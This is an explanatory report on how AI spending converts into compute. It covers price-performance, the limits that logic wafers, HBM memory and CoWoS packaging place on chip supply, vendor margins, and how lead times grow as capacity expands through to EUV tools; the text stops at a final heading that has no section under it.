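# Does more AI spending buy proportionally more compute? Chip supply limits and vendor markups

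## What does it mean to convert AI spending into compute?

Companies that develop AI models spend heavily on computing power, or compute. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI training and inference (running a finished model for its users). The best-known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development.

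Forecasters often want to know how much compute AI spending will buy a year or three years from now. They usually multiply projected spending by projected compute per dollar. The accuracy of that forecast depends on what happens to chip prices when every developer wants more chips at once.

### What the money buys

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, using a lot of data, until its outputs improve. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train its final version. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs around 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP per second. The exact figure depends on how precise the numbers are. As a rough rule, halving the bits per number doubles the speed.

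Accelerators differ a lot in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, therefore uses H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The conversion divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. These figures use peak rates, and performance on real workloads can differ.

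### Who stands between the dollar and the chip

A developer typically rents chip time from a cloud provider, a company that owns data centres and rents out the machines in them. The rent has to cover chips, servers, networking, buildings and electricity, plus the provider's profit. The provider's upfront spending on chips, data centres and power equipment is called capital expenditure, or capex. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

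The provider buys its accelerators from a chip designer. Nvidia is the largest, with about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The result is a set of files that specify the chip's physical layout. Most designers own no factory, so they send the files to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading AI chips.

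TSMC prints many copies of the circuit on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon typically 300 mm across, and cuts it into logic dies, the parts of the accelerator that do the calculations. A logic die needs fast access to data, which it gets from stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is the most expensive component of an accelerator, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. They ship it to TSMC, which mounts dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains. TSMC and the memory makers all depend on ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of EUV tools, the lithography machines needed to print the finest layers of advanced chips.

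Some firms fill several of these roles. Google designs TPUs, installs them in its own data centres and trains its own models on them. It pays Broadcom, a supply partner, where another company would pay Nvidia, so two developers can face quite different prices for similar computing power.

Every firm in the supply chain keeps part of each dollar and passes on the rest. Each firm also has limited capacity, so the stage with the least capacity limits how many accelerators can be finished. Logic wafers, CoWoS and HBM have all been in short supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, and the accelerator must still be installed after delivery. Lead time is the total time between committing money and receiving working capacity.

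### The standard identity

The calculation that links money to training compute has three factors:

**training compute = spending on chip time × price-performance × utilisation**

Price-performance is the computing power obtained per dollar at the price the buyer pays, measured here as the FLOP a chip could perform at peak speed in the time that one dollar rents. Utilisation is the fraction of this peak that the training run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. It also cites a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that reached 43% to 52% by trying to maximise utilisation.

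Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by training time, peak speed per chip and utilisation. Spending affects this total only through the number of chip-hours it buys, which is spending divided by the price of a chip-hour. A developer that owns its chips can do the same calculation by spreading the purchase price over their working life. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an H100 price of $40,000 and a speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to estimate that each dollar of hardware provides about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year.

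Suppose a chip performs up to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour, and a developer has $100 million for one training run. The money buys 50 million chip-hours, enough to run 20,000 chips for about 104 days. At peak speed, the chips would perform 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. At one-third utilisation, they would perform 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Now let the budget double. The result depends entirely on the rent:

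| Spending | Rent per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2.00 | 50 million | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| $200 million | $2.00 | 100 million | 12.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| $200 million | $2.50 | 80 million | 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| $200 million | $4.00 | 50 million | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

If spending on rented chips doubles from $100 million to $200 million and the rent stays at $2.00 per chip-hour, compute doubles. If the extra demand pushes the rent to $2.50, compute rises by 60%. If no more chip-hours are available at any price, the rent rises to $4.00 and the second $100 million buys no additional compute.

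### Where the assumption hides

Applying the identity to the past requires no theory of prices, because the price is the one that buyers paid. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) uses the identity in reverse, multiplying the chip-hours of known training runs by the rental prices of the time to find what the runs cost. Epoch AI did much the same for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, starting from a cluster of somewhere between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s.

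Economists and forecasters also use the identity to divide past growth into its sources. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reports that the training compute of leading models doubles every six months, or grows 16-fold in two years. Chip efficiency doubles in that time, so the remaining factor of 8 must come from spending. This calculation is sound as a description of past growth, but it doesn't show that another eightfold rise in spending will deliver another eightfold rise in compute on top of the gains from chip progress.

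Projections that convert AI spending into compute usually assume that price-performance depends only on the date. Epoch AI estimates that the chip performance a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, and a forecaster can extend that trend without considering how many chips anyone will order. The timeline model summarised in *Transformative AI and Compute*, for example, forecasts the price of compute and the willingness to spend separately, then combines them to estimate compute. Because the quantity bought doesn't affect the price in this model, doubling the spending always doubles the compute, regardless of how many chips factories can make.

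Rents for AI chips have changed a lot. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the rental market, reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. A dollar spent renting the same chip therefore bought about 28% less compute than it had five months before. At the end of November 2026, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply and falling rents. Rents on a four-year-old chip are an imperfect guide to what Nvidia charges for a new one, but they show that compute per dollar can fall while the technology improves, which a trend line fitted to chip generations cannot capture.

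### Four distinctions

Much of the disagreement about money and compute comes from people answering different questions. Four distinctions keep them apart.

**Short run and long run.** In the short run, firms have a fixed set of factories and machines, which they can only use more intensively or allocate differently. In the long run, they can build more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that building a chip factory takes three to five years. A factory begun today will therefore add little or no supply over the next one to three years, though plants already under construction may open in that time.

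A single developer can increase its computing power faster than chip production grows by taking a larger share of the chips, but the industry as a whole cannot. According to the same report, major AI companies can sustain their growth this way in the near term, and chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from scaling at current rates until 2030 if investment continues. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. This comparison is loose because spending and computing power are different quantities.

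The **average price** of compute is the total bill divided by the number of units bought, and the **marginal price** is what the next unit costs. If a developer rents 100,000 H100s on old contracts at $1.70 an hour each and adds 20,000 at $2.35, its average price rises to about $1.81. Anyone who uses that average to predict how much compute the next million dollars will buy will overestimate it by 30%. When the old contracts expire and all 120,000 chips rent at $2.35, the hourly bill is $112,000 higher than it was before the expansion, or $5.60 for each added chip. A single developer can attribute most of that increase to other buyers' demand, but for the industry as a whole, the higher price on chips it was already using is part of the real cost of getting more.

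**Market price and manufacturing cost.** An accelerator's price can be far from what it costs to make. Epoch AI's sales database records the price to the final customer, not the production cost. An earlier Epoch AI report, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, recommended research into Nvidia's profit margin so that later estimates could subtract it from retail prices to get a lower bound on hardware cost. The market price determines how much compute a buyer gets for their money, while the manufacturing cost reflects the wafers, memory and machine time that went into the chips. A rise in spending may mean more chips, or the same chips at a higher markup.

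### Margins, rents and elasticity

Gross margin and the markup ratio both measure that gap. Gross margin is the share of the sale price left after the direct cost of the goods. If an accelerator sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to make, the gross margin is 75%. The markup ratio is price divided by cost, in this case 4. These numbers are invented, but the margin is close to the company-wide 74.8% that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Gross margin is larger than profit because chip designers' salaries and other overheads still come out of it.

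Scarcity rent is a narrower concept. It is the income a seller earns because supply cannot expand, above the minimum it would have accepted to provide that supply. If a cloud provider would have rented out a chip for $2 an hour but a shortage lets it charge $3, the extra dollar is scarcity rent. A high margin may include little scarcity rent. A chip designer with no close rival can charge four times a chip's cost even when its suppliers have spare capacity, and some of that margin pays for developing the next chip.

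Supply elasticity is the percentage rise in quantity supplied for each 1% rise in price, over a stated period. If rents rise by 10% and the amount of chip time on offer rises by 5%, the elasticity is 0.5. It is zero in the last row of the table above. The proportional rule holds only if the elasticity is so high that sellers meet any order at practically the going price. The period matters because a supply that hardly responds within six months may respond strongly within five years.

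### Two claims to test

Critics of the proportional rule make two separate claims, which they often conflate. The first is that over one to three years, factories, packaging lines and memory makers cannot expand as fast as spending, so part of any extra spending only raises prices. The second is that high margins waste part of each dollar. On this view, a buyer who pays four times what a chip costs to make gets a quarter of the compute they could have had, and the rest of the money goes to shareholders.

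Spending can still buy proportionally more compute when margins are high. If the markup ratio stays at 4 and chips are available, twice the money buys twice the chips. The claims about supply limits and markups are also in tension. If factories are full, halving the price of an accelerator produces no more accelerators, so the industry gets the same compute for less money. Lower margins can increase total compute only if someone in the supply chain has spare capacity or time to build more.

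## Which part of the supply chain limits how many accelerators can be made?

An accelerator needs fixed amounts of logic dies, HBM and CoWoS packaging, so whichever runs out first limits production. Spare capacity in the other inputs doesn't help, since an extra die is useless without memory. Packaging was the scarcest input in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM became the scarcest later in 2025. In late 2026 all three are short, and it is harder to say which is scarcest.

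### The scarcest input sets the total

For a single chip design, the number of accelerators that factories can finish is the smallest of three limits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its AI Chip Components data gives formulas for how much of each input a batch of chips uses. Turned round to give output, they are:

- **Logic limit** = logic wafers × accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield
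- **Packaging limit** = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
- **HBM limit** = gigabytes of HBM ÷ gigabytes per accelerator × packaging yield

Yield is the fraction of items that work. Die yields at advanced factories are typically 50% to 85%, and they fall as dies get larger. Packaging yield appears in all three lines because a failed package ruins the dies and memory already attached to it. CoWoS capacity is also measured in wafers, because TSMC cuts 300 mm discs into the silicon layers that sit under the dies and memory.

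Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB of HBM. Suppose one logic wafer holds enough dies for 30 B300s and one CoWoS wafer holds 15 packages (round numbers for this example). Suppose also that 70% of the dies and 95% of the packages work.

| Input | Supply | Needed per B300, before losses | B300s it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 10,000 wafers | 1/30 of a wafer | 199,500 |
| CoWoS | 10,000 wafers | 1/15 of a wafer | 142,500 |
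| HBM | 28.8 million GB | 288 GB | 95,000 |

The factories can finish 95,000 accelerators, limited by the supply of HBM. Doubling the logic wafers raises the logic limit to 399,000 but adds no accelerators, and doubling CoWoS packaging capacity adds none either. Doubling the HBM raises output by only 50%, to 142,500, because packaging then becomes the limit.

Better packaging yield raises all three limits. In the example, an improvement from 95% to 98% would add 3,000 accelerators without any new wafers or memory. But *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) put the yield above 98% in May 2026, so further improvement can add at most about 2% more output.

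The limiting part also depends on the chip. The same 28.8 million GB of memory would supply about 342,000 H100s, which have 80 GB each, so packaging or logic would probably run out first. A designer can ease a memory shortage by putting less memory on each chip, but a new design takes a year or longer and may run some models more slowly. Over a few quarters, the mix of memory, packaging and logic that each accelerator needs is nearly fixed.

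### Working backwards from chip sales

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, and chip designers do not report how much memory goes into each product. Epoch AI therefore uses the number of chips sold to infer how much of each input went into them. It first estimates how many accelerators of each type four US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) sold each quarter, then uses formulas to convert those numbers into wafers and memory.

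Factories use these inputs well before a sale, so the model has to assign them to earlier dates. Epoch AI assumes a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before it ships. For a chip sold in the second quarter, it assigns two-thirds of the packaging and HBM to the first quarter and one-third to the second. It assumes finished logic wafers leave the factory about ten weeks before the accelerator ships.

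Sales figures also exclude chips that had been made but not yet sold. Epoch AI counts these by estimating how much of the inventory on Nvidia's and AMD's balance sheets belongs to AI chips, then dividing by the component cost of one chip. It also adds 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips that Nvidia could not sell after the US tightened export rules in April 2025. Those chips used memory and packaging that could have gone into accelerators for other customers.

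The other half of the calculation is total supply. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from its 3 nm and 5 nm processes (names for successive chipmaking generations, 3 nm being the newer) by an estimated price per wafer. It then scales up the result, assuming TSMC has about 90% of world capacity. For CoWoS, it interpolates between industry analysts' year-end estimates. It measures HBM supply in dollars, using a world market of about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

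### Packaging first, then memory

Dividing use by supply gives the share of each input that the four designers took. Four of the quarters show the change most clearly:

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity | Share of HBM by value |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging capacity was almost full around the start of 2025. TSMC then added CoWoS capacity faster than the chip designers' needs grew, so their share of that capacity fell to 83% in the second quarter and stayed near that level.

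Nvidia's share of the world's HBM, by contrast, rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, as its purchases nearly tripled while the market only doubled. This happened for two reasons. First, new chips carried far more HBM. A B300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100. Second, the US restricted HBM exports to China from December 2024. Chinese companies had bought heavily just before the rules took effect, including around 7 million stacks from Samsung in that month alone, by SemiAnalysis's estimate. Once those companies dropped out of the market, US designers bought much of the HBM that would have gone to them.

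The shares give a rough ceiling on how many more accelerators the four designers could have made by taking the rest of an input. Their share of HBM at the end of 2025 was 97%, so the remainder would have supported about 3% more accelerators. The remaining packaging would have supported about 19% more. If TSMC had doubled its CoWoS capacity that quarter, memory would still have limited the increase to about 3%.

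Even these ceilings are probably too generous, because the remainder is not all spare capacity. Other designers use some of it, and part of it may be error in the estimates, as Epoch AI notes. One production line can also be full even when average use is below capacity. In mid-2025 the chip industry reported unsold stock from CoWoS-S, the older version of the process, which TSMC uses for Google's and Amazon's chips, among others. Supply of CoWoS-L, the version that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips need, was still tight.

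The annual figures are more reliable than the quarterly ones, and they agree well with outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while JP Morgan estimated 192,000. For Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is 69%, and the research firm TrendForce's is 68%.

The 97% figure for HBM is one of the less certain ones. Epoch AI assigns a large part of Nvidia's year-end inventory to the last quarter of 2025, although the balance sheet dates from late January 2026. Some of that inventory was memory that Nvidia had stockpiled and not yet put into chips. Under Epoch AI's central assumptions, Nvidia stockpiled about $1 billion of memory that quarter, or 9% of the quarter's HBM supply. Nvidia was buying ahead because it expected a shortage, and this left less memory for other buyers at the time.

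### Why Epoch AI's packaging figures differ

Epoch AI's published figures for the four designers' share of CoWoS capacity in 2025 look inconsistent. One analysis gives over 90%. The article that introduced the later AI Chip Components explorer gives roughly 80–85%, and the explorer's methodology gives 87% for the year.

The last two figures differ because the 80–85% covers only the period after packaging eased, while the 87% also includes the first quarter, when the designers took 99%.

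The 87% and "over 90%" figures differ mostly because they measure supply over different periods. The earlier analysis compares chips sold in 2025 with packaging capacity over a year that starts and ends eight weeks earlier. That window includes the last weeks of 2024, when TSMC had much less capacity, and leaves out the last weeks of 2025, when it had the most. Total supply over that window is 580,000–625,000 wafers. The explorer uses the calendar year, and its figures for Nvidia (377,000 wafers, or about 59% of the total) imply a supply of roughly 640,000. The designers' 87% of that larger total would be 89–96% of the smaller one.

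The two models also make different assumptions about Nvidia's inventory of unfinished chips. The earlier one assumes that half had reached packaging, and the later one assumes 70%. This affects the shares somewhat, but the change of period alone is enough to explain the difference.

The same cause explains a smaller mismatch for logic, where the earlier analysis gives about 12% for 2025 and the explorer's methodology gives about 10%. The earlier analysis covers a window that starts in September 2024 and contains 3.2–3.5 million wafers, while the explorer's figures for calendar 2025 total about 3.8 million. The explorer's quarterly figures are the better guide to whether packaging limited output after early 2025.

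### Why logic wafers were a softer limit

TSMC's advanced factories were also busy in 2024 and 2025, even though AI accelerators used a small share of their logic wafers. Phone makers, PC makers and networking companies bought nearly all of the remaining 90%. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers together.

An AI chip designer that wanted more wafers could outbid some of the other customers, as Epoch AI argues, without waiting for a new factory. If AI chip designers used 10% of the wafers, they could double their supply by taking one in nine of everyone else's. Accelerators sell for far more than phone chips, so their designers can pay more per wafer.

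AI chip designers had much less room to displace other buyers of HBM and CoWoS, because both are used almost entirely for AI chips and hardly any other buyers were left by late 2025. Chinese companies had been the one large group of other HBM buyers, but export controls had already cut off most of them. After that, a designer could get more HBM only by taking it from another AI chip designer or by waiting for memory makers to produce more.

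The argument about logic has limits. TSMC plans its wafer production with customers years ahead, and a buyer can't take over a rival's wafers mid-quarter. According to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary* of TSMC's October 2025 earnings call, managers already described capacity for AI chips as very tight in both wafer production and packaging.

The 10% figure also combines 3 nm and 5 nm wafers. Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips use the 5 nm family, but its next generation, Rubin, moves to 3 nm. Epoch AI estimates that 3 nm wafers made up only about 37% of the combined supply in 2025. If AI designers had needed the same number of wafers but all at 3 nm, they would have taken about 27% of the 3 nm supply. The same amount of compute would need a smaller share, because newer processes fit more computing power on each wafer. But a general move to 3 nm still leaves AI designers with fewer other customers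 to outbid.

### Wafers in late 2026

The earlier softness in wafer demand has largely gone. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, an analyst suggested that demand for 3 nm and newer wafers was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, would not give a number but called the gap very big. TSMC was building more 3 nm factories and, in the meantime, converting 5 nm machines to make 3 nm wafers.

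Three months later, on TSMC's October call, Wei still described the gap as large, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. Customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded, and he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. But 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports from the same call that TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Both accounts agree that wafers were short at the time.

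Ordinary processors (CPUs) now also compete with accelerators for these wafers, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, need a lot of CPUs alongside the accelerators. TSMC makes both with the same advanced processes, and Wei said in July that the company was working with customers to balance the supply between them. A company building data centres for agents is less likely than a phone maker to give up wafers when the price rises, since its accelerators are less useful without the CPUs.

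### Packaging in late 2026

TrendForce provides the best evidence that the CoWoS shortage is easing. *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, a note on the first half of 2026 by the consultancy Cortex Advisory, cites TrendForce's estimate that the shortfall would narrow from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by the end. Monthly capacity would reach 120,000–140,000 wafers by then, well above the 90,000–110,000 that Epoch AI had assumed. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites industry talk of 200,000 or more a month in 2027.

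A 10% shortfall still leaves some demand unmet, though, and other reports from the second half of the year show little relief. In July Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still listed CoWoS among the capacity in short supply. In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described a possible price rise of up to 20%, which TSMC had not confirmed. TSMC would have little reason to consider raising prices if it expected to have idle packaging lines soon.

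An analyst also asked Wei in July whether he was worried about EMIB-T, a competing packaging process from Intel. Wei said he welcomed it because extra packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell more wafers. That makes sense only if some customers could get wafers but not packaging for them. For those customers, packaging was the tighter constraint in mid-2026, even though wafers were also short overall.

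CPUs may also take up some of the new packaging capacity. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand for agent-related processors will increase AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share. If that happens, TSMC will use CoWoS for more non-accelerator chips than it did in 2025, and total capacity will be a poorer guide to how many accelerators it can package.

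### Memory in late 2026

All three HBM makers had effectively sold out when Epoch AI launched its explorer in May 2026, and Epoch reported that the shortage was expected to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV tools to equip them. Buyers usually finance a supplier's factory only when they can't get what they need by paying a bit more per unit.

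Cortex Advisory agrees that HBM replaced packaging as the main limit in the first half of 2026, but it argues that Nvidia's certification of suppliers matters more than their capacity to make more chips. Nvidia has to test and certify each maker's HBM for each generation of accelerator, so it can't use memory from an uncertified supplier, however much that supplier produces. In June Nvidia certified all three makers to supply HBM4, the newest type, for Rubin. Early estimates gave SK Hynix about 60–70% of the orders and Samsung about 20–30%.

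In the formula above, the supply of HBM should include only memory that works with the chip in question, so certifying a new supplier can raise that figure quickly. But once Nvidia has certified all three makers and all three have sold out, more HBM has to come from more production or from better yields on existing lines.

### Which input binds now?

HBM is the most likely main limit. It had the highest measured share at the end of 2025, it has few buyers outside AI, and both Epoch AI and Cortex Advisory identified it as the main limit in the first half of 2026. Leading-edge wafers, especially at 3 nm, are almost as likely and may have become just as limiting by the autumn. Packaging is less likely to be the main limit than it was two years ago because capacity has grown so quickly, but it still holds back some customers.

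Saying that all three inputs are tight is much safer than ranking them. Epoch AI's estimates stop at the end of 2025, and the evidence for 2026 consists mainly of company statements, trade reports and analysts' forecasts. TSMC knows its own wafer and packaging lines well, but its comments can't establish whether memory is scarcer. Its demand estimates also depend on what customers tell it. Wei joked in July that each customer's account is true but that the accounts are not true when combined. TSMC therefore checks the progress of data centres itself, and in October it still found more demand than it could meet.

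The ranking can also change within months. Wei said that TSMC spends more on whichever tools are the bottleneck. He said these are sometimes in wafer production and sometimes in packaging, and that even chip-testing machines had run short. Spending on the bottleneck tends to keep the limits close together. If there is enough HBM for 100 accelerators, enough packaging for 105 and enough wafers for 110, doubling the supply of HBM adds only 5 accelerators. To double the number of accelerators, the industry would have to come close to doubling all three.

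Nearly all of this evidence dates from before November. At the end of that month, The Information reported unsold servers, so buyers may, at least for a while, want fewer accelerators than the factories can make. If so, none of the three inputs would limit production, and extra spending could buy more compute without waiting for new capacity. But one report of falling rents is not enough to show that this will happen, particularly since TSMC had seen no sign of weaker demand six weeks earlier.

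## How quickly can capacity be added?

When factories are full, producing more compute requires new machines and buildings. Adding a packaging line takes around a year, upgrading an existing chip factory (a fab) takes about two, and building a new fab takes two to five. A single developer can often get accelerators much sooner, but only by taking chips that another buyer would have used.

### From rented chips to new factories

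In September 2025 Epoch AI published an essay on how lead times grow with the size of an investment. The group estimated what would hold up one AI developer at each level of spending, and for how long:

| What holds the developer up | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time | More chips in the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 | No |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | No |
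| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | No |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | No |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years | Yes |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years | Yes |

We added the last column to Epoch AI's estimates. In the first four rows, the developer gets either chips that factories would have made anyway or a place to run chips. Only the last two rows describe ways to increase the total number of chips.

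Rented capacity is available almost immediately because cloud providers set aside some chips for short bookings. Amazon, for example, lets customers reserve 512 GPUs for up to two weeks. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes longer. Meta waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before the H100.

These lead times assume that the seller has chips to spare. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says that Google asked TSMC for more TPUs late in 2025. TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026, and anything beyond that had to wait for 2027. Patel pieced this account together from supply-chain data, so the details may be wrong.

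Epoch AI estimates that data centres usually take one to two years to build. Patel says they take less than a year and notes that Amazon has built some in eight months. The largest sites can take much longer. Meta expects to finish Hyperion, which will draw over 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began.

Packaging is the quickest part of chip production to expand. In July 2026 Chen reported lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, and in October Tom's Hardware reported eight months. Installation and testing take more time, so a packaging line ordered today would probably start running in about a year if TSMC has a building ready.

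Upgrading a fab takes longer because its most important machines come from ASML, which delivers them 12 to 18 months after an order. Installing them and raising yields brings the total to about two years. For a new fab, Epoch AI assumes about three years of construction, as at TSMC's Arizona site, plus time for permits and preparation. Patel's estimate of two to three years is shorter mainly because it covers only construction.

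The investment levels in the table apply to one developer. The industry as a whole passed the last level some time ago, since Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were planning a combined capex of about $600 billion for 2026. Much of that money doesn't buy chips for 2026. Google's share includes deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029, according to Patel, and construction work on data centres that will open in 2027. Dividing one year's capex by the price of an accelerator therefore overstates how much compute arrives that year.

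### A year's delay for every tenfold increase

Epoch AI used its table to argue that growth in compute would soon slow. Nobody knows what a much larger investment in AI will earn, so investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They will probably expand about tenfold, release products, look at the returns and then decide whether to continue. Each expansion also takes longer to build than the last, so investors have to wait longer to see the returns.

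A straight line fitted to the table's midpoints implies that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in investment.

OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

Epoch AI's five-year delay is longer than the increase in lead time because it lets the delays accumulate. A trillion dollars is about 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 tenfold increases, so the lead time itself grows by only 1.8 years. A simple rule gives roughly the same answer as Epoch AI. Suppose the first 2.2-fold increase takes a year, the second 1.3 years, the third 1.7 years, and so on, as the lead time grows with the size of the cluster. The trillion-dollar cluster then arrives four to five years late.

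This rule assumes investors wait for one expansion to finish before they commit to the next. If they order early enough for projects to overlap, the longer lead time delays the whole series only once, by 1.8 years, and the cluster arrives in about 2032. Buyers in 2026 were ordering well ahead. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that some of ASML's customers had asked about placing orders for 2029 and even 2030. The shorter delay therefore looks more realistic, at least while buyers remain confident.

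The size of the effect is also uncertain. Epoch AI's main estimate is a year per tenfold increase, but it writes in its closing caveats that the figure might be 4 months "instead of 8 months", and 8 months doesn't match the main estimate. If delays accumulate, 8 months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in 2033 or 2034, and 4 months in 2032.

Epoch AI also gives reasons why the slowdown might be milder. Better benchmarks could let investors judge the returns before a product is on sale. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay for a crash programme. And xAI built Colossus, a data centre with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. However, xAI put it in an idle appliance factory, as Patel mentions, and filled it with chips from Nvidia's existing production. A determined company can therefore shorten the data-centre stage, but Colossus did not increase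 the industry's supply of chips.

Developers' spending had not slowed a year after the essay. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold in Epoch AI's extrapolation. This is only weak evidence against a slowdown, because part of the growth may come from OpenAI getting a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI similarly notes that its forecast covers a developer's whole stock of compute, and that training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if developers used more of that stock for training.

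### How many EUV tools does a gigawatt need?

Patel expects EUV tools to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. He bases this on how many tools it takes to make one gigawatt of AI chips, which is enough chips for a data centre whose servers draw a gigawatt of power. His calculation uses Nvidia's Rubin generation as the example.

An EUV tool prints a pattern by shining extreme ultraviolet light onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. One exposure of a whole wafer is called a pass. A 3 nm wafer needs around 70 patterned layers, about 20 of which need an EUV pass. Memory makers also use EUV for DRAM, the memory chips they stack to make HBM.

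| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for 3 nm wafers | 55,000 wafers × 20 passes | 1.1 million |
| Passes for all wafers | 3 nm wafers, plus 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM | About 2 million |
| Passes per tool in a year | 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% | About 591,000 |
| Tools per gigawatt a year | 2 million ÷ 591,000 | 3.4 |
| Tools by the end of 2030 | 250–300 in early 2026, plus about 430 more | 680–730 |
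| AI chips per year | 700 tools ÷ 3.5 tools per gigawatt | 200 gigawatts |

The arithmetic is right. Patel rounds 3.4 tools up to 3.5, and the 430 new tools follow from his forecast that ASML will make 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. The total of 2 million passes is the least certain figure. It leaves 900,000 for 5 nm and DRAM wafers, or about five passes per DRAM wafer, and Patel doesn't explain where that number comes from.

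The 200-gigawatt ceiling is also generous. It assumes that every EUV tool in the world makes chips only for AI data centres, not for phones or PCs, and it counts tools that ASML delivers during 2030 as if they had worked all year. ASML builds each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months. Leaving out the 2030 deliveries lowers the ceiling to about 170 gigawatts.

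But the calculation ignores improvements in the tools, as Patel acknowledges. Their throughput has more than doubled since the early models, and ASML sells upgrades for machines already in fabs. Memory makers also hope to stack DRAM cells vertically by the end of the decade or soon after, which would let them make far more memory with each EUV pass.

### Will EUV tools limit the next three years?

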